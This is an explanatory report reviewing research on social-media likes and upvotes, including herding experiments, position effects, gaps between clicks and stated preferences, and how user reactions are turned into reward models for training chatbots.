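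Participants spent an average of 8.3 seconds looking at posts they clicked on and 7.8 seconds looking at other posts. "Clicking" here means leaving a visible response, usually a like or another reaction. The difference was not statistically significant, but the sample was small and viewing times varied widely, so this is weak evidence that there was no difference, and the results are compatible with a gap of as much as four seconds. Participants spent about six seconds longer on posts they commented on than on posts they left alone, so a comment may be a better sign of attention than a like.

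Men clicked Like about half as often as women after the researchers accounted for other factors. People also clicked more if friends had written more of the posts in their feed, but daily time on Facebook made no significant difference. A post that mainly reaches women could therefore collect more likes than an equally good one that mainly reaches men.

In the interviews, some participants said they hadn't clicked because a post wasn't interesting enough. Others had paid attention but held back because of who would notice. Some were thinking of the poster. One man avoided liking women's swimsuit photos in case it made the women uncomfortable, and other participants did not want to encourage vague appeals for sympathy. Others worried about onlookers, including one participant who had stopped liking anything after an acquaintance complained that he liked other people's posts but not the acquaintance's.

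Participants also withheld clicks to influence Facebook's algorithm, much as some listeners withhold likes from songs they enjoy. A woman whose husband has diabetes was interested in an advertisement about managing the condition but did not click it because an earlier click had filled her feed with similar ones.

Ellison and colleagues show that people have such reasons, but not how often they act on them. The interviewers asked specifically about posts that participants had looked at but not clicked on, which may have made deliberately holding back seem more common than it is. Concern about who might see a like may also account for fewer withheld likes than the interviews suggest, since Chuai and colleagues found no detectable rise in likes on risky posts after X hid likes from the public.

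Choosing not to click could still bias counts against certain kinds of post. Ellison and colleagues suggest that stories about complex or distressing subjects may fade from feeds because readers don't know what to say and feel that a quick reaction would be inappropriate. People may also respond to such posts somewhere else, in which case Facebook's count of reactions doesn't distinguish them from people who scrolled past. One participant, whose friend wrote "Please pray for my family", did not react on Facebook but texted to ask what was wrong, and learned that someone had died.

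## How earlier votes change later votes

Sinan Aral, who studies social influence at MIT, once went to Yelp to give an average New York restaurant three stars. He recounts in *The Problem With Online Ratings* (MIT Sloan Management Review) that he saw a five-star review praising its prices beside the rating button, and gave it four stars instead. The reviewer may have reminded him of a real merit, which would make four stars the better-informed rating, or Aral may just have gone along with the reviewer's enthusiasm.

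A displayed score can affect the next vote by three routes:

- **Exposure.** Many sites put items with higher scores nearer the top, where more people see them and can vote on them. This happens even if nobody looks at the score.
- **Evidence.** A reader who can't tell whether a comment is accurate may take a score of 200 as a sign that it is.
- **Conformity.** A reader may vote with the majority because disagreeing is uncomfortable, without having changed their mind.

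Earlier votes can change an item's exposure, and so how many people vote on it, without changing what they think of it. People may also vote to conform, so their votes can differ from their opinions. Treating earlier votes as evidence of quality is less obviously a problem, because a reader who learns from others may vote more accurately. But their vote then partly repeats earlier votes, so 200 upvotes no longer represent 200 separate judgements.

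### Adding votes at random

Ordinary voting records can't easily show whether earlier votes change later ones. Comments with high scores tend to receive more upvotes, but they would even if nobody could see the scores, because a good comment appeals to both early and late readers. Aral made this point to MIT News.

*Direct and Indirect Influence on Likes in Social Media* (Kozitsin and Proskurnikov, 2026) analysed over 19,000 likes on 308 local news posts on VKontakte, a Russian social network. Users were more likely to like a post if friends of their friends had liked it, even when none of their own friends had. This could be social influence, but people also tend to befriend others with similar tastes, and VKontakte may show popular posts to more users. The researchers could not see users' feeds and acknowledge that they cannot fully separate these explanations.

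An experimenter can separate the effect of earlier votes from the effect of a comment's quality by adding votes at random. Comments that receive an extra upvote by chance are, on average, as good as those that do not, so any later difference between the groups comes from the extra vote.

In *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor describe a five-month experiment on an unnamed news site similar to Reddit. They randomly assigned 101,281 comments to start with one upvote, one downvote or no added vote. The site ordered comments by recency, not score, so the added vote should have had little effect on how many people saw a comment. The experiment therefore mainly tested the effects of evidence and conformity.

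Comments that started with an upvote finished with scores 25% higher on average. The mean score on the site was 1.9, so the increase was about half a point. The upvote also made comments 30% more likely to reach a score of 10 or more.

An added downvote had no such lasting effect on a comment's final score. It made readers more likely to downvote the comment too, but it increased upvotes even more, and the two responses cancelled out. Some readers were trying to correct the downvote. A reader who upvotes a comment because its score seems unfairly low is voting strategically, so corrective votes also depend on earlier votes.

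Friends of a comment's author were quicker to follow an upvote with their own and to counter a downvote by upvoting. Added upvotes and downvotes both led more people to vote, which raised scores because the site's users mostly upvoted.

Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains how the researchers tested whether this higher turnout fully explained the results. They compared the share of upvotes within groups of users and found that it changed, with little evidence that the added votes attracted different types of voter. Aral concludes that people's opinions were changing. However, the experiment recorded votes, not private opinions, and a person who conformed without being persuaded would have voted the same way.

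If people follow positive votes but correct negative ones, ratings will tend to drift upwards. Aral suggests this may help explain why five-star ratings are so common on Amazon. Students in the experiment described earlier, who could not see anyone else's ratings, rated a randomly chosen CD less favourably than Amazon reviewers had. Some of the difference may therefore come from herding as well as from who chose to buy and review the CD.

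### Why one downvote did more damage on Reddit

In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) ran a similar experiment on Reddit from September 2013 to January 2014. Every two minutes, a program gave the newest post on the site an upvote, a downvote or nothing. A second program did the same for new comments on a fast-rising post. The researchers checked the scores four days later and subtracted the votes they had added.

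| What received the added vote | Average effect of an upvote | Average effect of a downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the news site | +25% | No lasting effect |
| Posts on Reddit | +11% | −5% |
| Comments on Reddit | No significant effect | −37% |

The added upvote also made Reddit posts 24.6% more likely to reach a score of 2,000, and the added downvote made comments 46.6% less likely to do so.

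Downvotes most likely have different effects because sites differ in how votes affect a comment's visibility. On the news site, a downvoted comment stayed where it was, and readers who thought the vote unfair could correct it. Reddit orders comments by their votes and by default displays only the top 200, so in a long discussion, one downvote may push a new comment out of sight before anyone can upvote it. An early upvote makes a post more visible, and because most votes on Reddit are upvotes, a larger audience usually means a higher score.

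Glenski and Weninger did not record where each comment appeared on the page, so they could not test this explanation directly. Their results on vote timing give it mixed support. They delayed some votes by up to an hour, by which time visibility should matter less. With longer delays, the evidence for an effect on comments weakened, but the effect on posts hardly changed.

The lack of friendships on Reddit may also have contributed. On the news site, friends helped reverse downvotes, but more than 99.9% of the Reddit comments that the researchers examined were replies to someone the commenter had never replied to before.

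The comment results are also less reliable than the post results. Each comment was supposed to have an equal chance of being assigned to each of the three groups, but the groups contained 35,704, 31,830 and 28,952 comments. Chance alone would almost never produce such large differences in a sample of this size. Either the assignment was not fully random, or some groups lost more comments than others. Either problem could have distorted the comparison.

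### The effect of position on attention

In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) studied a post's position separately from its displayed score. They showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of the site's popular feed. Each participant saw three sets of ten posts and chose one to three posts from each set to read further. The researchers rotated the order, so a post that appeared first for one person appeared seventh for another. They hid the upvote and comment counts in half of the conditions.

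Participants chose the top post about 36% of the time, and posts in positions six to ten about 23% of the time. In the researchers' statistical model, moving a post from the top to the lower half of the feed reduced its odds of selection by about 40%. But only 27 of the 585 participants said position had influenced their choices.

Participants also rated posts for relevance, quality and whether they seemed exaggerated or misleading. Position affected which posts people wanted to open but had no detectable effect on any of these ratings.

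If 1,000 people saw two equally good posts in these positions, about 360 would open the top one and 230 the lower one. If a tenth of those readers upvoted, the posts would get 36 and 23 upvotes. This is only an illustration, because the experiment measured what people wanted to read, and many Reddit users vote on posts without opening them.

Displaying the counts had no significant effect on people's choices, but the estimate was compatible with anything from a 23% fall to a 63% rise in the odds of choosing a post. Every post had also already reached the popular feed, so participants learned little from seeing a high count.

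Scores seem to matter more when people use them to choose between comments. *Beyond Likes* (Wu and Zhao, 2025), a preregistered experiment, found that displaying popularity scores from other users made participants more likely to choose the popular comment. Some participants also saw an "expert" score, which was an AI system's rating of how constructive each comment was. They chose the comment with the higher expert score 68.5% of the time, compared with 50.9% for participants who saw only the popularity score. Because the expert score didn't come from other users, people who followed it were probably treating it as evidence rather than conforming to a majority.

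### How one early vote can grow

A simplified example shows how much difference one vote could make. Suppose 100 people read a comment one after another, and all of them vote. A reader using their own judgement has a 40% chance of upvoting and a 60% chance of downvoting. But once the score reaches +2, every later reader upvotes, and once it reaches −2, every later reader downvotes.

If the first two readers happen to like the comment, the score reaches +2 and the other 98 people also upvote, for a final score of 100. The score can also go up and down for a while before it reaches either limit. Allowing for this, the chance that it reaches +2 first is

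0.4² / (0.4² + 0.6²) = 0.31

Now suppose the author's friend upvotes the comment before anyone else sees it. The score starts at +1, so the first reader has a 40% chance of taking it to +2. Otherwise it returns to zero, from where it still has a 31% chance of reaching +2 first:

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.31 = 0.58

In this example, the friend's early upvote raises the chance of a very high score from 31% to 58%, even though most readers would have downvoted the comment if they had judged it independently. The final score may also contain very little information. If the first reader agrees with the friend, the other 99 copy them, so a score of 101 reflects only two people's opinions.

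If the site had hidden the score until everyone had voted, about 40 readers would have upvoted and 60 downvoted, leaving the comment at around −20. The friend's vote would have changed that by one point.

Real readers follow scores less strictly than this. The experiment on the news site found an average increase of 25%, and many people there upvoted comments that had a negative score. Each follower in the example may be acting reasonably, since a score of +2 is some evidence that a comment is good. But later readers can't tell which upvotes came from people who judged the comment for themselves.

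### The same songs in eight separate worlds

To see how much earlier choices can change a result, researchers need to run the same process several times from the same starting point. Salganik, Dodds and Watts did this with music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They built a website where 14,341 participants, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked.

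Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero. They measured a song's quality by its popularity among participants who could not see the counts, whose choices would not necessarily match a music critic's.

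Popular songs took a larger share of downloads in all eight worlds than among the independent participants. A song's share also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. The participants and songs were comparable, so much of this variation came from which songs the early participants happened to download.

Quality still mattered. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Songs of middling quality varied most in rank. If votes work similarly, a large difference in score between two posts is reasonable evidence that the higher-scoring one is better, while the order of posts in the middle of a ranking may depend a lot on chance.

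The researchers ran two versions of the experiment. In the first, the website placed the songs in a grid, in a different random order for each person, so popular songs had no advantage in position. The download counts alone made success more unequal and less predictable. In the second version, participants in the eight worlds saw a list with the most downloaded songs at the top, and both effects were stronger. The list gave popular songs better positions and also made their popularity more obvious, so the experiment does not show how much each change contributed.

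In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) showed 12,207 participants the songs' true order of popularity in reverse. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the reversed order did not last across the market as a whole.

Salganik and colleagues suspect that social influence is stronger in real markets, where advertising and critics also play a part. But their participants knew nothing about the bands and may have relied on the counts more than people do when they judge something familiar.

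### Correcting votes after the event

Sites cannot replay their history eight times, but many of them know the order in which votes arrived. Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, use this information to estimate what voters would have done under equal conditions. They applied their method to 120 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users vote on answers. For each vote, the model is

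P(upvote) = σ(q + λR + νL + β / (1 + D))

Here q is the answer's quality, R is the share of its earlier votes that were positive, L is its length relative to other answers, and D is its position, with 1 at the top. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) converts the sum into a probability. For each community, the model learns separate values of λ, which measures the influence of earlier votes, and β, which measures the influence of position.

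Suppose q = 0, λ = 2, β = 1 and length has no effect. If an answer is in first place and 90% of its earlier votes were positive, the sum is 1.8 + 0.5 = 2.3, and the next vote has a 91% chance of being an upvote. If the same answer is in ninth place and half its earlier votes were positive, the sum is 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, and the chance is 75%.

After estimating these influences, the model calculates how people would have voted if all the answers had been in the same position with equal numbers of upvotes and downvotes. In one of the researchers' artificial examples, two answers each receive three upvotes, one while ranked first and the other while ranked second. The method gives the lower-ranked answer a slightly higher quality (0.486 against 0.466), because upvotes are harder to get in lower positions.

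In another example, one answer receives three upvotes followed by three downvotes, while the other receives alternating upvotes and downvotes. Both have a net score of zero, but the first gets the lower estimate (−0.146 against −0.118). Its downvotes went against a favourable majority, so the model gives them more weight.

Nobody knows the quality of the real answers, so Liu and colleagues compared their rankings with two substitutes, the sentiment of users' comments and helpfulness ratings by the AI model GPT-4o. In 75% of the communities, the new ranking correlated better with GPT-4o's ratings than either the ordinary vote score or an earlier correction method did. The correlations were still low. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings, the correlation in the politics community rose from 0.08 with ordinary scores to 0.26 with the new ranking. In philosophy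 it rose only from 0.15 to 0.17.

The two substitutes are also not independent of each other, because GPT-4o read the comments before rating the answers. The votes could have influenced the people who wrote those comments.

The data cover only votes cast, so the method cannot measure how many people saw an answer and did not vote. Its position effect measures whether people who vote are more favourable to answers near the top, which is different from the effect that Chan and colleagues found. One possible reason for a position effect is that Stack Exchange normally ranks answers by upvotes minus downvotes, while R records only the share of votes that were positive. Readers may therefore infer from a high position that an answer has many votes, which R does not capture.

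The correction also assumes that only an answer's length affects both its earlier treatment and the next vote. An author's reputation could also affect both. If readers upvote a famous author's answers both early and late because they admire the author, the model's estimates of herding or quality may wrongly include the effect of that admiration.

### Support that adds little new evidence

Most votes come without reasons, so it is hard to tell whether a late voter judged independently. In elections for Wikipedia administrators, however, editors vote publicly over about a week and usually write a short explanation. An official called a bureaucrat then reviews the discussion and decides whether to promote the candidate. *Endorsement Without New Evidence* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 198,275 votes from 4,003 of these elections, held between 2003 and 2013.

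The researchers used word lists and other textual signs to score the substance of each voter's explanation. For example, citing a candidate's years of work on a particular backlog adds information that "Support, per above" does not. Later voters used more phrases of agreement and cited less evidence. This held even when the researchers compared the same people's votes across elections, so the pattern was not simply due to less thorough voters arriving late. The changes were small. Between the first and last voter, deferential language rose by 0.12 standard deviations and references to evidence fell by 0.08.

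Later voters explained their votes less, but they did not seem to be following the running total. The drop was larger in close elections than in landslides, the opposite of what one would expect if people were joining a clear majority. Once Chen and colleagues accounted for how much text earlier voters had written, a voter's place in the order no longer mattered. They conclude that people add less when they think others have already covered the relevant evidence.

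A thin explanation can be sensible, since the voter may have read and checked the evidence and seen no point in repeating it. The researchers cannot distinguish such voters from those who agreed without checking, and they have not yet compared their automated scores with human readers' judgements. They found no sign that elections with thinner explanations produced worse administrators, judging by how active the administrators were and whether Wikipedia later removed them for cause.

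A candidate with 95% support from 80 voters may be a good choice, even though far fewer than 80 people contributed independent evidence. Bureaucrats did not appear to allow for this when they decided close cases. Chen and colleagues suggest that sites could let voters mark whether they are adding evidence or endorsing someone else's, and show the two counts separately. Voters could also write down their reasons before seeing anyone else's.

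For one-click votes, a simpler option is to hide the score for a while, as Reddit has let its forum moderators do for new comments since 2013. Readers then have no score to conform to or treat as evidence, but if the site still orders comments by their votes, early favourites continue to get more exposure. Chan and colleagues suggest shuffling the top posts to reduce that advantage, though readers would then have to look through more posts that don't interest them.

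## How closely clicks match considered judgements

Researchers can test how well clicks match people's considered judgements by comparing clicks with other evidence. They can ask the same person to rate an item again later, ask in a survey whether the person wanted to see it, ask experts to assess it, or check whether the person comes back to the site.

These benchmarks can disagree. Suppose someone likes a video about a miracle diet. A week later they give it two stars out of five and say in a survey that they want fewer such videos. A dietitian calls the advice wrong, yet the person opens the app every day. The dietitian is the best judge of the video's accuracy, but can't say whether the viewer enjoyed it. The viewer's daily visits are some evidence about the feed as a whole, but almost none about this video.

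### How often people disagree with themselves

Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009), in *I Like It... I Like It Not*, had people rate the same films more than once. The typical difference between a person's ratings of the same film ranged from about 0.56 to 0.82 stars across comparisons, measured as a root-mean-square, which gives extra weight to large changes. If every change were one star, 0.56 would mean that people changed about 31% of their ratings (0.56² ≈ 0.31).

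In *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error*, Jasberg and Sizov (2017) had people rate film trailers several times. Only 35% of participants rated consistently, while about half used two different ratings and 15% used three or more. Jasberg and Sizov then tested three simple rules for predicting the ratings. One rule, which predicted that people would repeat their first rating, could be the best or the worst of the three, depending on which round of ratings they used as the test.

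This makes it hard to tell which of two algorithms predicts people's opinions better. If their average errors are μ₁ and μ₂, with μ₁ the smaller, and the errors vary between rounds with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, then

chance of ranking them wrongly = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With average errors of 0.90 and 0.92 and standard deviations of 0.02, the worse algorithm would win about 24% of the time.

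People also rate inconsistently, which limits how closely clicks could match any benchmark. If a person's repeated ratings of the same items correlate at 0.8, even a perfect measure of their average opinion would correlate with a single rating at only about 0.89 (√0.8). Some of the mismatch between a like and a later survey answer is therefore noise, and some may be a real change of mind.

This noise matters less in a total of thousands of reactions than in a feed based on one person's history. It can't explain why people would regularly click on things they say they don't want.

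### A model of impulsive and reflective preferences

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a person scrolling through a feed. It introduces the model with the example of a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips. The host may refill the bowl, thinking that the guest loves chips, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away. The model assumes that the platform sincerely wants to make its users happy, so any harm comes from misreading their behaviour.

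The user in the model has an impulsive side and a reflective side. If an item appeals to the impulsive side, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective side decides. It also decides whether to visit the platform in the first place, knowing that the impulsive side may prolong the visit. The model has four variables:

- v̄ is the average value of an item to the reflective side while it is still interested.
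- W is the value of what the user could otherwise do in the time that one item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective side is still interested.
- p is the probability that an item makes the impulsive side want another, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

On average, the user sees 1/(1 − q) items while still interested and gains v̄ − W from each. The impulsive side then keeps them there for another p/(1 − p) items, and they lose W on each. This gives

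items seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Raising p increases the number of items seen and reduces the value to the user. For example, if v̄ = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8:

| Moreishness (p) | Items seen per visit | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

When p is 0.9, the user would see 14 items on a visit and end up worse off by 4, so they don't visit. If a platform gradually made its content harder to stop consuming, visits would get longer until the user suddenly quit.

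Visits can also get longer because the content has improved. If p stays at 0 and q rises from 0.8 to 0.875, the user sees eight items and gets a value of 8, while the user in the table who sees eight items gets a value of 2. The platform can't tell these two users apart by the length of their visits.

Appealing to impulse is not always harmful, because items that people find hard to resist may also be more valuable to them. If v̄ = 2 + 0.8p, raising p from 0 to 0.5 increases the user's value from 5 to 6. Raising p further to 0.8 reduces the value to 4.2, even though the user sees nine items.

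Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys and return visits to find out what kind of content a platform has. A survey could ask people how satisfied they were after each visit. In the model, visits beyond a certain length become less valuable the longer they last if p is greater than q, and more valuable if q is greater than p. A platform could also look at how many people visit on a given day. If fewer people visit but they stay longer, the content is probably moreish and of low value.

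Return visits are a good benchmark only if people decide to visit after some thought. Someone who opens an app out of habit will keep returning whether or not they value it. People also see a platform's posts without choosing to visit, such as when a friend sends them a video through another app.

The model shows how use and value could diverge, but not how often they do. It also assumes that a person's reflective preferences are their real ones, which is debatable. Because it models how long people stay, it applies to likes only to the extent that people give them as automatically as they scroll.

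### What algorithms learn from hurried choices

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) observe that a recommender system predicts clicks, while its designers hope to identify preferences. If people choose differently when they act automatically, the system will learn their automatic tendencies. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested this with people's tendency to favour others of their own race or gender, which many would disown.

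In the first experiment, 981 participants chose four films from a list of recommendations by strangers. The researchers randomly assigned each recommendation a name that suggested the stranger's race and gender. Some participants had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. The others had 15 minutes and a much slower clock. The researchers then trained one algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones, and had both rank films for the same set of people. A second experiment repeated this with 753 white men.

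| Condition | Extra chance of choosing a film recommended by someone from the participant's own group | Extra places the algorithm gave such films |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, unhurried | 1.4 percentage points | About 1 |
| First experiment, rushed | 3.1 percentage points | 2.7 |
| Second experiment, unhurried | 0.8 points (not significant) | 1.9 |
| Second experiment, rushed | 0.5 points (not significant) | 3.3 |

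The first experiment fits the theory well. In the second, hurrying did not detectably increase favouritism in people's choices, yet the algorithm trained on the rushed choices showed more of it. Agan and colleagues present this as evidence that an algorithm can reveal a bias too small to detect in the choices. That may be true, but the theory depends on hurrying making people more biased, and the result doesn't show that it did so for these participants.

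An algorithm can exaggerate a small bias when it ranks items by predicted probability. Suppose it predicts that a user has an 18% chance of choosing each of five films recommended by people of the user's own race, and a 17% chance of choosing each of five films recommended by people of other races. It will rank all five films recommended by the user's own group first.

Agan and colleagues also audited Facebook. In the United States, 662 people shared their screens with interviewers and rated posts near the top of their News Feeds by how much they wanted to see them. Among posts that participants wanted to see equally, Facebook ranked those by friends of the participant's own race 1.19 places higher on average. In India, where 200 people took part, it ranked posts by friends of the same religion 1.11 places higher. The researchers detected no favouritism in either country in "People You May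 Know", the feature that suggests new friends. In a separate survey, people said they thought more carefully about adding friends than about interacting with posts.

For 104 of the American participants, the researchers also recorded the last ten posts each person had reacted to or commented on. People of the participants' own race accounted for 44.7% of the posts they most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten posts in their feeds and 59.9% of the posts they had interacted with. Participants' interactions therefore favoured their own race more than their stated preferences did.

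The favouritism in News Feed may reflect automatic prejudice, or it may arise because people like posts to keep up friendships and their closest friends are more often of their own race. The favouritism remained when the researchers excluded posts from family, but that doesn't separate close friends from distant ones. The comparison with friend suggestions is also loose, because participants rated how familiar suggested friends were, not how much they wanted to add them.

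### What Twitter users said about their timelines

Milli and colleagues audited Twitter in February 2023 with 806 users in the United States. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, without being told which timeline each came from.

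Comparing the two timelines helps to separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of whom users choose to follow. Someone who follows many angry people will see angry tweets in both timelines, but if the ranked timeline is angrier, the ranking is probably part of the reason.

Tweet authors expressed considerably more anger in the ranked timeline, by 0.47 standard deviations across all tweets and 0.75 among political ones. Partisanship and hostility towards the political side the reader opposes each rose by 0.24 standard deviations. Participants also said that these tweets made them feel worse about the other side (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08).

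For each tweet, participants said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. They rated the political tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological timeline. But they rated its tweets overall 0.06 standard deviations higher, presumably because it did better on other subjects. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based ranking, even though participants in this study said they wanted its political tweets less.

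These results don't show that likes in particular are misleading, because Twitter's ranking also counted other actions, such as replies. The audit cannot show what a ranking based only on likes would have selected.

Milli and colleagues then built Twitter timelines ranked by stated preference. They scored each of the roughly 20 tweets a person rated as 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and kept the ten with the highest scores. The tweets in these timelines were happier, less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement-based ones.

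Feeds based on what people said they wanted were less partisan mainly because they contained fewer tweets from the other side. They also contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Asking people what they want may therefore produce a more agreeable feed that also reinforces their existing views. Ranking the less hostile tweet higher when a person rated two tweets equally reduced this problem.

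This part of the study was exploratory. There were only about 20 tweets to choose from, so few may have been civil ones by political opponents. The engagement-based algorithm had picked about half of the tweets. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

The findings on group loyalty differ from those of Agan and colleagues, who found that people's stated preferences favoured their own race or religion less than Facebook's ranking did. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may prefer their own political side deliberately as well as automatically. If so, giving them more time to think would not remove the preference.

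### Young adults and low-quality news

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) measured quality partly by standards that did not come from users. It used reliability ratings of news sources from the company NewsGuard, and also classed conspiracy theories and highly partisan pages as low quality.

Participants aged 19 to 24 had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, according to how much they wanted similar posts in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources, but did not react to such posts significantly more often.

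The study can't show how common this gap is, because the researchers wanted to interview people who had it and excluded four who did not. The final sample was only 20 people. The one-minute limit and the instruction to react instinctively may have widened the gap, since people had time to consider what an ideal feed should contain when they used the coins.

In the interviews, participants arranged up to 15 posts into a feed for one of three invented people: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. Their feeds matched a ranking by the posts' original engagement less closely than random orders did. Participants also put more trustworthy sources near the top.

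These feeds remained politically mixed, unlike the timelines based on stated preference in the Twitter audit. This may be because people arranging a whole feed can see when it becomes one-sided, while people asked whether they want more tweets like this one are judging a single tweet. The participants were also choosing for someone else, from a collection that the researchers had balanced. People might recommend varied news to a stranger without wanting it themselves.

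### The case for trusting clicks

Surveys also let people say they want more science and less gossip without having to read any science. Respondents may also want to seem responsible to the researcher, or to themselves. To reduce this problem, Agan and colleagues didn't tell participants the purpose of their study, and none of the 50 they asked guessed that it was about race. Kim and colleagues used invented people partly for the same reason. Neither precaution helps if people have an unrealistic view of what they enjoy.

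What people say on reflection is also not necessarily more authentic than what they click on. Suppose someone says in a survey that they should watch more documentaries, but after work they watch quiz clips, enjoy them and have no regrets. A platform that replaced the clips with documentaries would be following an ideal that this person holds but doesn't want to live by every evening. Agan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know for certain what a person's "true" preferences are, and that careful choices can be prejudiced too.

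This defence is consistent with the model of impulsive and reflective preferences. If p is low, people stay because they are interested, so engagement is a reasonable guide to value. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such content to salad, which a host can safely refill. They also point out that minimising regret would be a poor goal, since people who never use a platform have no regrets about using it.

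There is some direct evidence that clicks carry information about what people want. In the American audit of Facebook, posts that people wanted to see tended to rank higher in News Feed. Overall, the Twitter users slightly preferred the tweets that the algorithm chose. Both rankings also use signals other than likes, so the evidence for likes alone is weaker.

The broadest evidence on upvotes comes from *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, by Goyal, Lambert and colleagues. They took 16,000 highly upvoted comments from 80 subreddits, half from 2016 and half from 2022, and asked GPT-4o for up to three qualities that explained each comment's success. Humour and relatability were common in almost every community, while other qualities, such as empathy, clarity and accuracy, mattered only in some.

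Goyal and colleagues compared the results with two earlier surveys about what people value on Reddit. The qualities matched 14 of the 21 things that moderators said they wanted to encourage. They also matched 11 of the 29 that ordinary users named, or 11 of 18 after the researchers excluded broad categories, such as a community's size, that a comment's text could not reveal.

This overlap is some evidence that voters often reward what their communities say they value, but the study's method weakens it. The researchers asked GPT-4o what made each comment highly upvoted, which may have biased it towards naming good qualities. It could answer that a comment did not deserve its upvotes, but it did so only 135 times. Two people checked a sample and found that 77% of the qualities it named were present. More importantly, the researchers extracted qualities only from highly upvoted comments. If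 low-scoring comments were just as clear and empathetic, upvotes would not be favouring those qualities.

Another part of the study did compare high-scoring and low-scoring comments. The researchers combined automated measures of supportiveness, agreement and politeness into a single measure of prosocial behaviour. In most subreddits, more prosocial comments were less likely to be highly upvoted, even though prosocial behaviour was the quality moderators most often said they wanted to encourage.

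Moderators and voters may want different things. A good joke can be neither supportive nor polite, and a community that upvotes it may be expressing what it values. The automated measures may also fail to detect kindness expressed as teasing. Still, upvotes seem to match what a community enjoys more closely than what its moderators think is good for it.

### How the match varies with content and signal

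A click is most reliable when the immediate reaction is what matters. If people laugh at a joke and upvote it, they need little further reflection to know it was funny. But readers may have to try a recipe, or check medical advice or a news report, before they know whether it is any good. Users who rate a chatbot's answer before acting on it may not yet know either.

Engagement and stated preferences seem to diverge most clearly on political content. Judged by users' stated preferences, Twitter's algorithm did slightly better than chronological order overall but worse on politics. A platform that measured only the overall figure would have concluded that its ranking matched what users wanted.

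Some actions involve much more thought than others, even on the same platform, according to a survey by Agan and colleagues of 576 adults about what they do on social media, streaming services and shopping sites. On TikTok, for example, letting a video play takes less thought than writing a comment, but the ranking has combined predictions of how long people will play a video with predictions of whether they will like it or comment on it. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms could learn from such differences. If turning on autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, viewing time is probably a worse guide to the value of the gossip.

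An action that takes more thought is not always better evidence of quality. Buyers on eBay thought carefully before giving sellers undeserved positive ratings, and a hostile reply to a politician may take longer to write than a friendly one. People may be thinking about retaliation, friendship or politics rather than quality. A private rating given after using a product or finishing an article avoids more of these problems than a public like, but it takes more effort, so fewer people will give one.

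## Turning users' reactions into a reward for language models

Chatbot developers can train a language model on users' reactions in three steps. First, they log each reply, the conversation before it, and any reaction from the user. Second, they train a reward model to predict the reaction from the text. Third, they have the language model write new replies, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model to write high-scoring replies more often.

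During training, the language model writes many replies that no user has seen, so developers need the reward model to score them. It can do this easily, but its mistakes also affect the language model. If the reward model gives high scores to a phrase for the wrong reason, the language model will learn to use that phrase.

### Paired comparisons and single reactions

The usual data for training a reward model come from paid annotators, who read two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one according to written guidelines. Developers then assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that an annotator prefers reply a to reply b depends on the difference between their scores:

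P(a preferred to b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)) = σ(u(a) − u(b))

Here u is the score and σ, as in the model of Stack Exchange votes, converts a number into a probability. If two replies have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. A reply that scores 1.1 higher has a 75% chance. Training adjusts the scores to minimise

loss = −log σ(u(chosen) − u(rejected))

Only differences in score matter, so adding 5 to every score would change nothing.

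An unsolicited reaction gives the developer one reply and a yes-or-no label, s, which is 1 if the user reacted and 0 if not. The reward model estimates the probability p of a reaction, and training minimises the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[s × log p + (1 − s) × log(1 − p)]

With enough data, the model does best by predicting how often users actually react to replies like this one in conversations like this one.

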